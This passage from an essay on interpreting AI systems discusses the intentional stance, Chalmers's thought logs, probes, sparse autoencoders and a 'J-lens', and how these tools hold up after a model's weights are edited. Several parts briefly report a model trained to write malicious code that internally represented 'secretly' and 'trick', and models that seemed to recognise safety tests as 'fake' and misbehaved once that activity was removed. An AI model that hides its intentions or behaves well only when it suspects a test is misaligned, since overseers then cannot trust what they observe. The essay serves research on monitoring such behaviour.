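An agent of this kind is easier to rewrite than anything Roden imagined, since anyone who can open the file can replace "party" with "funeral". The edit is also easy to understand, because the new desire is written in the file. But as with the mapmaker's recorded goal, the same sentence might lead to quite different behavior if the developers switched to a different language model.

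In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends a general test in the spirit of Dennett, which is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent with beliefs and goals. Being a computer at bottom doesn't count against a system, because people are at bottom collections of cells. To have free will, the system must also have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. Researchers can test this last condition more cleanly in a model than in a person like Ana, because they can edit the model. If they change what it seems to believe about cakes, and its code for an oven changes to match, they have some evidence that the belief makes a difference.

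Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks the intentional stance toward language models is a mistake. On his view, only digital electronics happens inside the computer, and people imagine the beliefs because they evolved to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. This argument is weak, because one could equally say that only electrochemistry happens inside Ana. His argument about prediction is better. Suppose a program multiplies numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table, and nobody knows where the table came from. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. We trust a pocket calculator because we also have a simple theory of how it works. Worden says that nobody can have such a theory of a neural network, since it would have to list billions of weights, and that further training only makes the theory more complex.

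A language model can't be a table of that kind, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages ten tokens long. Most are nonsense, but 70 billion weights still couldn't hold a separate answer to each of the sensible ones. The model has to rely on regularities, and an interpreter can hope to find some of them. Further training may even make a model simpler to describe in terms of beliefs and desires while making its weights harder to describe. Before this training, the model might continue a text in almost anyone's voice, but afterward it mostly behaves like one helpful assistant.

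Worden could rightly reply that nobody knows where these regularities stop, and that a safety engineer needs more certainty than Ana's colleagues do. But his standard would also rule out relying on people, whose brains nobody can describe with a simple theory either, and he himself calls our ability to read other people's minds highly unreliable.

Other critics object to the philosophy behind the stance. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that if being interpretable were enough for having a mind, we would ascribe mental states to too many artificial systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, Gemini's claim to be Qwen had no literal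 meaning. The customer who asks about platforms could still make good predictions by treating the model's words as if they were meaningful.

People who discuss AI risk online disagree about whether success in familiar cases justifies predictions about new ones. Much of their concern is about what a system might do in situations nobody has observed. Some argue that if being an agent just means being predictable by the intentional stance, then we learn nothing about such situations by calling a system an agent, because the label only summarizes the cases in which the stance has worked. Others reply that we can require an interpretation to keep working in new cases before we accept it. Both sides can agree that we need some further reason to expect it to keep working. Ana's colleagues have one because she is much like other people they have known in many situations. To have such a reason for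 a heavily edited model, an interpreter needs some knowledge of how the model works or how earlier models responded to similar edits.

### Reading attitudes from the inside

The philosopher David Lewis described an easier version of Davidson's problem, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but Chalmers notes that developers can know nearly everything about what an AI system computes. He proposes using this knowledge for propositional interpretability, which would explain a system by the attitudes that researchers find in its internal workings. The aim is a thought log, which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 percent chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move.

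To write the log, researchers would need at least a partial theory of which internal states amount to which attitudes. Davidson would deny that such a theory could be strict, but a log could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. The log would also have to include facts about the model's surroundings, because two identical copies guiding robots through different cities might have beliefs about different stations.

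Chalmers reviewed the existing methods and found that each supplies only part of a log:

- Causal tracing locates the activity that a model needs in order to recall one fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers have changed the fact to Rome, and the model then advised people to fly there to see the tower. But when they began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.
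- Probes can tell from a model's activity whether there is a black piece on a certain square in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the activity to indicate a white piece, the model's moves changed to suit. To train a probe, they need to know which claims are true, which is easy on a game board and hard almost everywhere else.
- A sparse autoencoder for one version of Claude sorted its activity into 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. Researchers could interpret just under half of them. Most seem to represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not whole claims.
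- Models that reason in words before they answer already produce sentences, but these often misdescribe or leave out what led to the answer.

We can know which concepts are active in a model without knowing what claim it is representing. If a log shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete claim could be one that the model wants to be true, fears or is only supposing.

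### Words a model is ready to use

Anthropic published a new method in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's present activity makes it more likely to produce, either now or later. It works in two steps. First, researchers run the model on 1,000 prompts and measure how small changes in activity at one layer affect the activity at the last layer, at that point in the text and every later one. They average these effects into a table of numbers, J. Then, for any new activity h at that layer, they compute

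word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because J is an average over many situations, the list shows what the model is generally ready to put into words, not just what it is about to output.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, a lens on the model's internal activity showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such internal contents to the few things going on in our brains that we can describe and control, such as a plan for where to shop. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

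The lens has also revealed things that a model's answers did not. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers removed the activity behind those words, the model sometimes misbehaved where it hadn't before. "Fictional" also appeared when a Claude model played another character. A similar check might help settle whether Gemini believed it was Qwen or was only playing a part, since role-play might be visible in its internal activity.

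The researchers used the lens to predict an edit's effect. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the words it is ready to say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it thinks when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior in uninterrupted conversations improved, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the activity associated with those words largely undid the improvement.

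This vocabulary partly fits what Roden thought a self-editing agent would need, because a machine can compute the scores from the agent's structure and activity. But the results are ordinary words such as "trick", which are hardly the "entirely different idiom" he expected. The vocabulary also expresses much less than talk of beliefs and desires. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and we cannot tell from the word "trick" whether the model is planning a trick or has noticed one.

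### Predicting without beliefs

Developers could also stop describing attitudes and words and describe only what the network computes. Chalmers accepts that such a description will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and desires. A developer who has the weights and the prompt can run a copy to see what the system does without a theory of what it wants, though the outputs may differ if words are sampled randomly.

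But she learns only what happens in the case she runs. Chalmers adds that a description of the computation may be too complex for people to follow, and that it doesn't explain why the system acted as it did or what different actions have in common. If a copy orders food, books a hall and writes to every resident of Smallville, she won't learn from its computations alone that it would also hire a band.

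Some patterns in a system's behavior may not correspond to any part of its mechanism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, with no component that represents discovered attacks. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks by watching its games, but an engineer who looked inside the program would find no common cause for them except the search.

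### When the system has changed since the last examination

How well an old examination predicts a system's behavior depends on what has changed since. If a developer examines a model and someone later gives it a new opening prompt, her probes and J-lens will still apply because the weights are the same, and she only has to use them on the new activity. If someone edits the weights, she has to re-examine the model and check that her tools still work on it.

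| Method | What it can predict after an edit to the weights | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribing beliefs and desires | Behavior that depends on attitudes the edit left alone, or that follows from a known new one | Side effects that nobody has asked about |
| An old probe | The presence of the attitude it was trained to find, if the model still represents it in the same way | A change in how the model represents it |
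| A J-lens computed again | Which words the edited model is ready to use in a given situation | Attitudes that a single word can't express |
| Running a copy of the edited model | What it does in the situations the developer tries | Situations she doesn't think of |

A probe trained before an edit is the most likely tool to mislead, because it will still produce confident outputs. If the edit reversed the direction that the model used for true and false statements, the probe would classify the model's true beliefs as false. To detect this, the developer would have to test the probe on new statements whose truth she knew. She can recompute the J-lens without such statements, because it requires only the new weights and a set of prompts. The J-lens is therefore better suited to a system that changes often, though she would have to recompute it after every edit that mattered.

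A thought log from before the edit would describe only the earlier system, and even a new log might not show what the edit had done. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active from those that a system has without using them, as Ana knows her train times while she is asleep. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activity and inactive ones in the weights. If someone gave a model the false belief that cakes bake at 450 degrees, a log of its active thoughts would show nothing unusual until a conversation turned to baking, so the developer would have to know what to ask about. She could learn this from a record of the edit if it included the training documents and not just the changed weights.

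These tools would help least if the system had replaced its own design. An old probe needs a certain number of activations in a certain order, and a new design might not have them. The J-lens would need a new definition if the new system no longer worked in layers or no longer produced words. The developer could still observe the system's behavior and try to make sense of it, as Davidson's interpreter would. If she had a copy that she could restart, she would have an advantage over anyone interpreting a human stranger.
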